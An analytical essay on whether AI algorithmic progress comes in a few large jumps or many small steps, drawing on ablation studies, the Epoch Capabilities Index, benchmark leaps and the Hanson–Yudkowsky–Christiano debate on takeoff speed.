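| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a 2017-style transformer | 4.69 | Experiment |
| SGD to AdamW (optimiser) | 1.87 | Experiment |
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 | Experiment |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | 1.44 | Experiment |
| GeLU to SwiGLU (activation function) | 1.17 | Experiment |
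| LayerNorm to RMSNorm (normalisation method) | 1.09 | Experiment |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 | Experiment |
| Mixture of experts | About 2 | Other studies |
| Better tokenisers | Up to 1.68 | Other studies |

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the leading design for language models before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can access earlier tokens directly. Switching from an LSTM to a fully modern transformer gave a combined gain of 6.28 times. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that innovations they did not test add less than another factor of 10. The total gain in small models is therefore less than a hundredfold, far short of 22,000.

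The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the individual gains. Multiplying the gains from the four changes that turn the 2017-style transformer into the modern one gives a factor of 3.43, but the measured gain was only 1.33, or 2.7 when the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably do worse than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Likewise, removing one innovation from a modern model can hurt it more than adding the innovation originally helped, so ablations can overstate the gain.

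The result also depends on how well the older method is tuned. The older optimiser, SGD, performed very badly with large batches of training examples. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap of 1.87 only after switching to smaller batches and other settings that suit SGD, and they cite recent work suggesting that the gap nearly disappears with very small batches. They also improved their LSTM by turning off dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting that the standard LSTM recipe recommended. Researchers who introduce an innovation have less reason to tune the older method this carefully, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the original papers report significantly larger gains than later comparisons do. A size distribution drawn from the original papers would therefore be biased upwards.

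*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports similar tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5. FlashAttention makes the same calculations run faster on a chip, so counting arithmetic operations, as Gundlach and colleagues do, would show no gain from it.

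### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They fitted a neural scaling law to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α).

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows.

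Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that the LSTM would need gives the transformer's gain at any scale. The gain is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

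The other scale-dependent change was a correction to the rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws under which a tenfold larger budget should go to a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's formula for loss, which they took as correct, to calculate how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. They did not test this change by experiment.

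The two sets of formulas give these gains at different scales:

| Training compute (operations) | Modern transformer over LSTM | Chinchilla rule over Kaplan rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 550 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3,300 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 8,000 | 7.3 |

The columns can't be multiplied, because the modern transformer in the middle column already has the right balance of model size and training text. The Chinchilla gain nearly vanishes around 10^18 operations and then rises, so a researcher who tested the Chinchilla rule only at that scale would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

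Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400-fold at 2 × 10^23 operations, their figure for the frontier in 2025. The switch to a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule contributes a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla rule contributes a factor of nearly 10. Together these make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Mixture of experts and the smaller innovations contribute a combined factor of less than 3. For 2012 to 2023, the total gain is 6,930-fold, about a third of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain.

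### An innovation without a single size

If this is right, the size of the transformer's advance can only be stated for a given amount of compute. The same is true of a size distribution of algorithmic innovations, because its shape depends on compute. For example, applying the maximum-likelihood formula for a power law to the seven experimental gains, with a cutoff of 1 and learning-rate schedules counted as 1.05, gives a tail index of 2.0. If more compute raises the transformer's gain from 4.69 to 846 and the other six gains stay the same, the index falls to 0.8, and the mean of the fitted distribution goes from finite to infinite.

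Neither estimate is usable. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.8 to 3.8 and from 0.3 to 1.5, and Clauset and colleagues recommend using at least 50 values for such an estimate. The innovations also aren't a random sample, since researchers test the ones that became famous or that later models kept. The gains overlap, so they are not independent.

If the extrapolation holds, the measured gains show that progress at the frontier was very uneven. With mixture of experts and the Chinchilla rule included, there are nine innovations, and the transformer accounts for about 58% of their combined size in orders of magnitude. Nine independent draws from a power law with a cutoff of 1 would be that uneven less than 1% of the time, whatever the tail index. The unevenness may only reflect the choice of innovations. The transformer also combines several ideas, including layer normalisation, which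 predates it. Counting these ideas separately would give a more even distribution.

In a 2025 passage that Josephson quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says that every frontier company regularly finds efficiency improvements, frequently about 1.2-fold, sometimes about 2-fold and "every once in a while" about 10-fold. It takes 12 or 13 independent 1.2-fold improvements to equal one 10-fold improvement, so this informal description fits either lumpy or smooth progress, depending on how often the 10-fold improvements occur.

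The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, could supply more data. Participants compete to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the shortest time. According to an informal analysis in the comments on Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the best time fell roughly as a power of the number of records, with an exponent of 0.80 up to about the twelfth record and 0.53 afterwards. On that fit, the typical tenth record would be about 9% faster than the ninth, and the typical 21st about 3% faster than the 20th. The pattern resembles the shrinking gains that Erdil and Sevilla found in video games. Estimating a tail would still require studying the scatter around the trend, and gains that appear only at large scale wouldn't show up in a contest with one small target.

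Scale dependence also makes it harder to say when an advance happened. A modern transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because developers keep training larger models. A mixture-of-experts transformer is about twice as efficient as an ordinary modern transformer regardless of scale, so the same series of models shows no efficiency growth when the ordinary transformer is the baseline. An innovation can therefore appear on a single date and deliver most of its gain over the following decade. A histogram of final sizes would show one very large advance even though users saw steady improvement.

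### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000 figure, accepts in an essay for Epoch AI that scale dependence probably plays an important role. He also notes that the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and under 10^17 for LSTMs, so the estimate at the frontier relies on extrapolating the trend by five orders of magnitude or more. The two curves may not keep diverging at the same rate over that range.

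Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the total gain by 2023 depends on the slopes of the curves. They started from a lower central estimate of 3,360 and made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the curves fixed at 10^16 operations. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding the curve fixed anywhere in the measured range, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more informative because the wider one includes curves that contradict the experiments. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

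The formal margin of error on each exponent is at most 0.001, much less than the 25% change (about 0.007). But Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning to matter more than statistical noise. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The earlier evidence that Gundlach and colleagues cite is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models found a steeper slope for transformers, but a 2022 study found little difference between several designs, including one that combined LSTMs and transformers.

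The assumption that the smaller innovations do not depend on scale also holds only approximately. Taken literally, the difference between the exponents 0.089 and 0.093 would raise their combined gain by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, or roughly double it over seven orders of magnitude. This would hardly change the overall picture, but such extrapolations are sensitive to differences of a few thousandths in an exponent.

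Confirming the full gain at 10^22 operations would require training an LSTM with about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is hard to justify for an obsolete design. A much smaller experiment, training LSTMs with up to 10^20 operations, would show whether the slopes stay different over another three orders of magnitude.

### What the ablations leave out

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it takes less compute to train and run than an ordinary model of the same size. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with a twofold efficiency gain, based on studies that mostly estimate a factor of 2 or less, though one estimates 3. If such models work best with a different ratio of text to model size, comparisons at the same ratio will understate their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues add that the gains from newer designs with many more experts might depend on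 scale. But even a factor of 6 would lower the share of the two large changes at the 2025 frontier only from 91% to about 82%.

Another complaint, from a commenter on Byrnes's essay, is that the experiments cover only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. The commenter lists about 15 untested ones from recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and estimates that one of these, the Muon optimiser, is worth a factor of 2. A co-author of the ablation study replied that most of these innovations came after mid-2023, the end of the period covered by both the paper and the estimate it tries to explain. That is a fair defence of the accounting for 2012 to 2023, but it leaves open whether progress since then has been equally concentrated.

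In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho finds it plausible that better data, rather than better algorithms, produced most of the measured progress. Developers now filter web text heavily, pay experts to write examples and use large models to generate training text for smaller ones. In one early case, a small model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of its performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used for the larger model, so the saving is not a gain at the frontier. For ordinary web text, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most common datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, though the comparison claims a factor of 10 for its own best dataset.

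Data quality is less likely to explain the 22,000 figure. Byrnes points out that the 2024 study measured how well models predicted text, and better training data improves those predictions only slightly when the test text stays the same. Better data raises benchmark scores more.

The ablation data also omit post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Ho's essay lists estimated gains of 5 to 30 times for individual post-training techniques and about 10 times for early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If those figures are roughly right, the data leave out some of the largest recent innovations. These gains are hard to compare with the ablation results because reasoning models also cost much more to run and the estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss.

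### Estimates of total algorithmic progress

Estimates of the overall pace differ widely:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI researchers, 2024 study | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.2 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's own best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The 2025 figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined scores on many benchmarks into one measure of capability. They assume that

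capability = k · ln(compute) + b,

where b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k, the return to extra compute, at 0.168 from three families of models by Meta, and found that b rose by about 0.30 a year. The yearly gain is then e^(0.30/0.168), or about 6. Under this formula an innovation saves the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that innovations could raise k instead, in which case the savings would depend on the amount of compute. They did not have enough frontier models at very different scales to test this, so they assumed that it doesn't happen. Their result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the scale dependence in the ablation study.

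Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that "algorithmic progress" lumps together five things that behave differently. He stresses that he has no experience training language models and that he wrote quickly.

- Changes to the learning algorithm itself. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that these have given less than a factor of 10 since 2018.
- Methods that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.
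- Engineering that makes better use of particular chips. This can bring large gains over a careless first version, but it has a ceiling, because no chip can be more than fully used.
- Better training data.
- Changes that add abilities instead of saving compute, such as training on human feedback or handling images.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that the drop could come from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. If he is right, a single list of "algorithmic advances" would mix gains that have a ceiling with gains that grow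 with compute, and a curve fitted to the whole list would not describe either kind.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The switch from LSTMs can't explain the fall, because GPT-2 was already a transformer, and neither can the growth of frontier models, because the target is a fixed, fairly modest loss. Some of the fall may come from engineering that saves time without saving operations, and some must come from innovations after 2023. Even so, 700 is far above the factor of 1.33 to 2.7 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the changes between early and modern transformers. Many modest gains that nobody has ablated together could account for much of the difference, which would make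 progress less concentrated than the ablations suggest. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also have to include scale dependence and what models can do beyond predicting text.

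## Steps between successive frontier models

Ablations measure one innovation at a time, but each released model contains many changes. Another way to measure advances is to compare each record-setting model with the one it replaced. The most useful data for this come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Between GPT-4 and mid-2026, the record score on the index rose in about 20 steps. Two steps were much larger than the others, but that is too little evidence to establish a heavy tail.

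### How the index works

The index uses a statistical model developed by Ho and colleagues. It gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On any one benchmark, equal gains in capability add equal amounts to the log-odds of the score. For example, if ten points of capability add 1 to the log-odds, they raise a score from 50% to 73%, and the next ten raise it to 88%.

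A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common, because the older model fails the hard ones and the newer one gets nearly everything right on the easy ones. Models released in between link the two. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The public index now uses more than 50 benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four to get a rating.

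Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores have meaning, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR. The time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes 50% of the time.

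Summarising a model in one number hides its strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### The sizes of 22 steps

Epoch AI published a table of scores in mid-2026 for an analysis of how long each model had led the index. Each step is the difference between one record score and the next. If same-day releases are counted separately, from weakest to strongest, there are 22 steps between GPT-4 (125.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3), with a mean of 1.6 points and a median of 1.0.

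The two largest steps came in late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The record rose by 5.9 points with o1-preview in September and by 6.2 points with o1 in December. Together these steps make up a third of the total rise. No other step exceeded 3 points.

Thin-tailed distributions can also look this lumpy, because they produce occasional large values. If steps followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.6 points, 22 of them would include at least two of 5.9 points or more about 11% of the time. This figure is too high because the two large steps themselves raised the mean. Holding the total rise fixed instead lowers the probability to about 5%.

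The result also depends on what counts as a step. OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, and it scored 0.7 points higher. Counting only the best model released on any day leaves 16 steps. Epoch AI later re-estimated the scores and added newer models, which extends the series to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The last column gives the probability that an exponential distribution with the same total would produce two steps at least as large as the second-largest one observed:

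| Series | Steps | Mean | Two largest | Their share of the rise | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records, mid-2026 scores | 22 | 1.6 | 6.2 and 5.9 | 34% | 5% |
| Best model of each day, mid-2026 scores | 16 | 2.2 | 6.6 and 6.2 | 36% | 18% |
| Best model of each day, later scores | 17 | 2.1 | 6.6 and 6.0 | 35% | 19% |

Even the 5% is weak evidence, because the 5.9-point threshold was chosen after seeing the data. The two large steps don't favour a lognormal over an exponential either. A lognormal fitted to all 22 steps has a σ of about 0.85 and predicts 0.55 steps of 5.9 points or more, compared with 0.58 for the exponential. The data therefore neither establish nor rule out a heavy tail.

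The choice of scale also affects the tail, because taking logarithms makes it thinner. If five points always double the time horizon, a step of 1 point lengthens it by about 15% and a step of 6.2 points by about 140%. If the steps in points were exponentially distributed with a mean of 1.6, the corresponding multiples of the time horizon would follow a power law with a tail index of about 4.5.

### Problems with the steps

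Most of the small steps are within the margin of error. In the later scores, the 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro runs from 156.1 to 161.2, a width about five times the median of the 22 steps. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a new record, so random error alone can create records. The evidence for the two large steps is stronger. The intervals for o1-mini and o1 don't overlap, and the lower end of o1-mini's is 3 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

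Scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch refits the whole index when it adds data. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. In the scores used for the 22 steps, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead, so Claude Fable 5 had not set a record. In the later scores, Claude Fable 5 led again, by 0.8 points.

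Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. The estimates of the most recent steps are therefore the most likely to change.

Step sizes also depend on when companies choose to release their models. If OpenAI had skipped o1-preview and o1-mini, models from Google and Anthropic would have raised the record to about 135 by early December 2024, and o1 would then have added 7.5 points in a single step. OpenAI's best model would have been just as capable by December, but the histogram would have had one very large step instead of two large ones. More frequent releases would have split the same rise into smaller steps.

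Using announcement dates instead of release dates would change the results again. OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, three days after releasing o1, but did not release it until April 2025. o3 scores 4.4 points higher than o1 on the index, although the version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released.

A step also combines the effects of compute and method. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. With the return to compute that Ho and colleagues estimated from Meta's models, this growth alone would add roughly 6 points a year to the index. A company that waits longer and trains a larger model will therefore usually take a larger step, even if its methods are no better.

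Finally, the pace increased during the period. Before September 2024, the record rose by about 1 point roughly every four months. After o1, it rose by an average of 1.9 points about every seven weeks, counting only the best model of each day. Pooling steps from the two periods makes the distribution look heavier-tailed than it was in either.

The time between steps does not reliably predict their size. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, more than three times as long as any later model in the mid-2026 data, but Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 1 point.

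### A jump or a faster trend

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, found that the best score on the index had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Progress can speed up in this way without any unusually large step, unlike a jump, which raises the level once and leaves the rate unchanged.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to tell the possibilities apart. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures, using only data up to some date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. For three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

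On this account, reasoning models brought both a jump in scores and a faster trend. In the later scores, Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. In a rough fit to those scores, the reasoning line was about 5 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024. The gap then grew by 8 points a year, so by mid-2025 the faster trend had added more to it than the initial jump.

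The jump was small by the standard of AI Impacts, which counted only jumps worth more than ten years of progress. The best model of September 2024 scored 6.6 points above the record set 84 days earlier. That put it about 0.9 years ahead of trend at 6 points a year, or 1.8 years ahead at the slower pace between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 3.3 points a year. At 6 points a year, a jump of more than ten years would take a rise of over 60 points, and the entire rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 was 36 points.

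Even this small jump is uncertain. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the speed-up may have been more gradual. It may also apply to a narrower range of tasks than it appears to, because the three measures that showed it concentrate on programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

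Epoch also cautions against crediting reasoning alone. Within the same few months, developers began spending more compute on each answer and using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). These changes overlapped too closely to separate their effects.

### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on single benchmarks can change much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In July, the foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

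Log-odds rose by 5.8 from March to September, about 28 times the typical first gain in Erdil and Sevilla's benchmark data up to 2021. The rise came in at least two steps, with 4.5 reached by July.

Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the capabilities index, almost a point below Claude Fable 5, so it did not set a record. The index record had risen by about 4 points since early March, which is fast but not extraordinary. One explanation is that ARC-AGI-3 has a steep slope, so a model that gains a few points of general capability can go from failing most tasks to solving many. Another is that developers worked on the skills it tests.

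The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model does. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second set-up, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The gap between the two scores is 6.4 in log-odds, larger than the rise from March to September. Log-odds exaggerate differences close to 100%, but anyone who compared the March score with the 99.9% would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the set-up.

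### Smooth averages of abrupt skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how abrupt changes in single skills can add up to a smooth average. They assume that a language model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help with far more text than others. If the kth most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1 + α)), and models learn the most useful skills first, the avoidable error after n skills is proportional to n^(−α). (This α is the exponent of a neural scaling law, not a benchmark's slope.)

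Suppose α is 0.1 and a model has learned 1,000 skills. The next skill turns failure into success on every problem that needs only that skill, but it lowers the avoidable error by just 0.01%. Learning another 1,000 skills lowers it by about 7%. Performance on one type of problem therefore jumps suddenly, while the average across all problems improves gradually.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task made up of many small puzzles, some far more common than others. Performance on each puzzle improved abruptly, but the average error followed a smooth power law. In real language models, the error on some tokens fell sharply at a certain model size, while on others it fell gradually. Their evidence that real skills follow the assumed frequencies is more tentative.

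When α is 0.1, the usefulness of skills has a power-law tail with an index of about 0.9, but progress is smooth because models learn the most useful skills first. The theory does not cover new methods that give models many skills at once, and such a method is one possible explanation for the large steps of late 2024.

### Whether sudden abilities are real

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

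Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that emergent abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of the metric. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all of them are right. If the chance of each digit being right rises from 50% to 90% and then to 99%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 35% and then to 90%. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large collection of tasks appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement became smooth.

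This is a good reason not to treat every jump in a benchmark score as a jump in the underlying skill. The jump can still matter, since an answer with nine of its ten digits correct may be useless. A change can be abrupt for users even if researchers could have predicted it.

Later work suggests that the choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even when measured with smooth metrics.

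In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that giving small models extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases, they could use this shift to predict whether ordinary models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. With compute growing fivefold a year, that gives about ten months' warning if someone has thought to test for the ability.

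## What the tail implies for sudden jumps and one developer's lead

Much of the interest in lumpy AI progress comes from a dispute over whether one project could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson agrees that change will be rapid once AI can replace most workers, but he expects many systems of similar ability to cause it. He thinks the main reason to expect a single dominant system is a belief that AI progress comes in unusually few, unusually large lumps. A team that found one might jump far ahead of the others.

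### AlphaGo Zero and the earthquake reply

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky first debated this in 2008. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. ("Foom" is their word for an AI system improving so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.) Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, ran on four of Google's specialised chips and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It played better than the earlier versions even though it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge.

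Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge and specialised components matter more than a system's basic design, and that this would keep any one laboratory from pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against this. He also stressed that Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in two years, without redesigning themselves.

Hanson replied that one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed, and that the same is true of one big AI advance. He added that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

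A calculation with invented numbers supports him on both points. Suppose someone gives even odds to two Pareto distributions, a lighter-tailed one with a tail index of 2 and a heavier-tailed one with an index of 1.2, and that AlphaGo Zero was ten times the lower cutoff. The chance that any single advance is at least that large is 1% under the lighter tail and 6.3% under the heavier one. But AlphaGo Zero attracted attention because it stood out among many advances. Among 100 advances, the chance of at least one that large is 63% under the lighter tail and nearly 100% under the heavier one, so seeing one raises the probability of the heavier tail only from 50% to 61%. If the next advance is also at least that large, the probability rises to 91%.

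The earthquake reply addresses only the size of the advance, though. Yudkowsky also argued about how DeepMind achieved it, with a simple design and no human examples, and the frequency of large advances has no bearing on that.

Hanson gives a separate answer in a post about Go programs on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A small, secretive team can transform one product, but a nation combines the work of many teams, so single innovations matter much less to it and it grows more steadily than a firm. A Go program has the scope of an ordinary software product, while an AI system competent at nearly every mental task in the economy would have a scope closer to a nation's. The same averaging argument explains why broad benchmarks look smooth, and in both cases it fails if one innovation improves most tasks at once. Hanson sees that possibility as the other side's key claim, and he asks its supporters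 for a dataset of software projects showing that some kind of AI innovation is more general and more lumpy than usual.

Language models have since provided some support for Yudkowsky's view on generality, because one training method now improves performance on many kinds of task. They provide less support for his view on lumpiness. Even the two large steps of late 2024 put the capabilities index only a year or two ahead of its trend.

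A commenter on Hanson's post gave a small example of the data he wanted. The developers of the winning program in Arimaa, another board game, reported how much each of a year's changes had added to its rating. The total was about 400 Elo points. A couple of changes added 80 each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added very little. The largest change therefore supplied about 20% of the total, but a thin-tailed distribution could also produce a share that large. If there were about 20 changes with exponentially distributed sizes, the largest would supply 18% on average.

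Whether the Go programs made a jump depends on who was watching. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covered the later debate, accepts that a rating chart kept inside DeepMind from 2014 to 2018 would have looked continuous, while outsiders saw a few sudden events. But the commenter objects that somebody can always find a measure afterwards on which progress was a straight line. AI Impacts says that AlphaZero, a related program that mastered several games, may have been a jump in the ability to play many games with one system, but it had not checked whether anyone had been trying hard to improve that ability.

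### Christiano's case for continuous progress

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual progress. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make it first, and that a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the world.

Christiano turned this into a prediction about economic growth, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Christiano expects it to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so growth would reach about 19% a year before it reached 100%. People would then see the transformation coming and have time to react. He puts the chance of a fast takeoff, with little such warning, at about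 one in three.

In a published 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The first nuclear reactor was nearly critical an hour before it became critical, but nearly critical reactors produce hardly any power. He also doubts that the intermediate stages would show up in economic output, because regulators can keep useful but imperfect systems off the market for years.

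Yudkowsky's favourite example is the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that had never been selected for. He adds that AI developers want useful systems and will look for such changes early. Yudkowsky grants that this should alter the curve somewhat, but sees no reason for it to make the curve smooth.

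The historical record gives Christiano's answer some support, since most of the jumps AI Impacts found were in features such as ship size, not in the performance people cared about most. But the first non-stop transatlantic flight supports Yudkowsky's answer, because gradual gains in range led to a sudden jump in the speed record.

Much of this disagreement is about how technology turns into impact, which evidence on the sizes of advances can't settle. Small advances of equal size could still produce a sudden change if the last one crosses a threshold, and large advances could produce steady growth if there are enough of them in different places.

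AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a large jump near human-level AI and found none of them convincing, though it calls the question open. Because jumps worth more than ten years of progress are rare, it asks why AI should be an exception. One argument is that developers could copy a finished system cheaply and run it everywhere. This is true of all software, and it rarely produces a jump because a slightly worse program is usually running everywhere already. AI Impacts bases its low starting probability of a jump on a small historical sample, but it is fair to ask for a reason specific to AI.

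### How much the largest advance supplies

One way to put numbers on lumpiness is to ask what share of all progress the single largest advance supplies. Suppose that progress is the sum of K independent advances. If their sizes are exponential, the expected size of the largest, divided by the expected total, is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) / K.

For a Pareto distribution with a tail index a above 1, the same ratio is approximately

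Γ(2 − 1/a) · K^(1/a − 1).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In this formula it always lies between 0.88 and 1, so the power of K does nearly all the work. The table adds a lognormal with the spread that Erdil and Sevilla estimated for benchmark gains:

| Sizes of advances | Largest of 10 | Largest of 100 | Largest of 1,000 | Typical share, largest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
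| Exponential | 29% | 5% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.08 | 37% | 9% | 2% | 8% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 28% | 9% | 3% | 6% |
| Pareto, a = 1.2 | 64% | 43% | 29% | 16% |

The last column shows how much rare cases can inflate a ratio of expected values. At a = 1.2, the median size of the largest of 100 advances is about 63 times the cutoff. When the largest is that size, the other 99 add up to about 340 times the cutoff, so the largest supplies 16% of the total. The column's figure of 43% is much higher because one advance occasionally dwarfs all the rest.

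The number of advances matters as much as the tail. If only ten separate a field from its goal, the largest supplies more than a quarter of the progress even when the sizes are exponentially distributed. So if intelligence is conceptually simple enough to build from a few insights, progress would be lumpy even without a heavy tail. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare.

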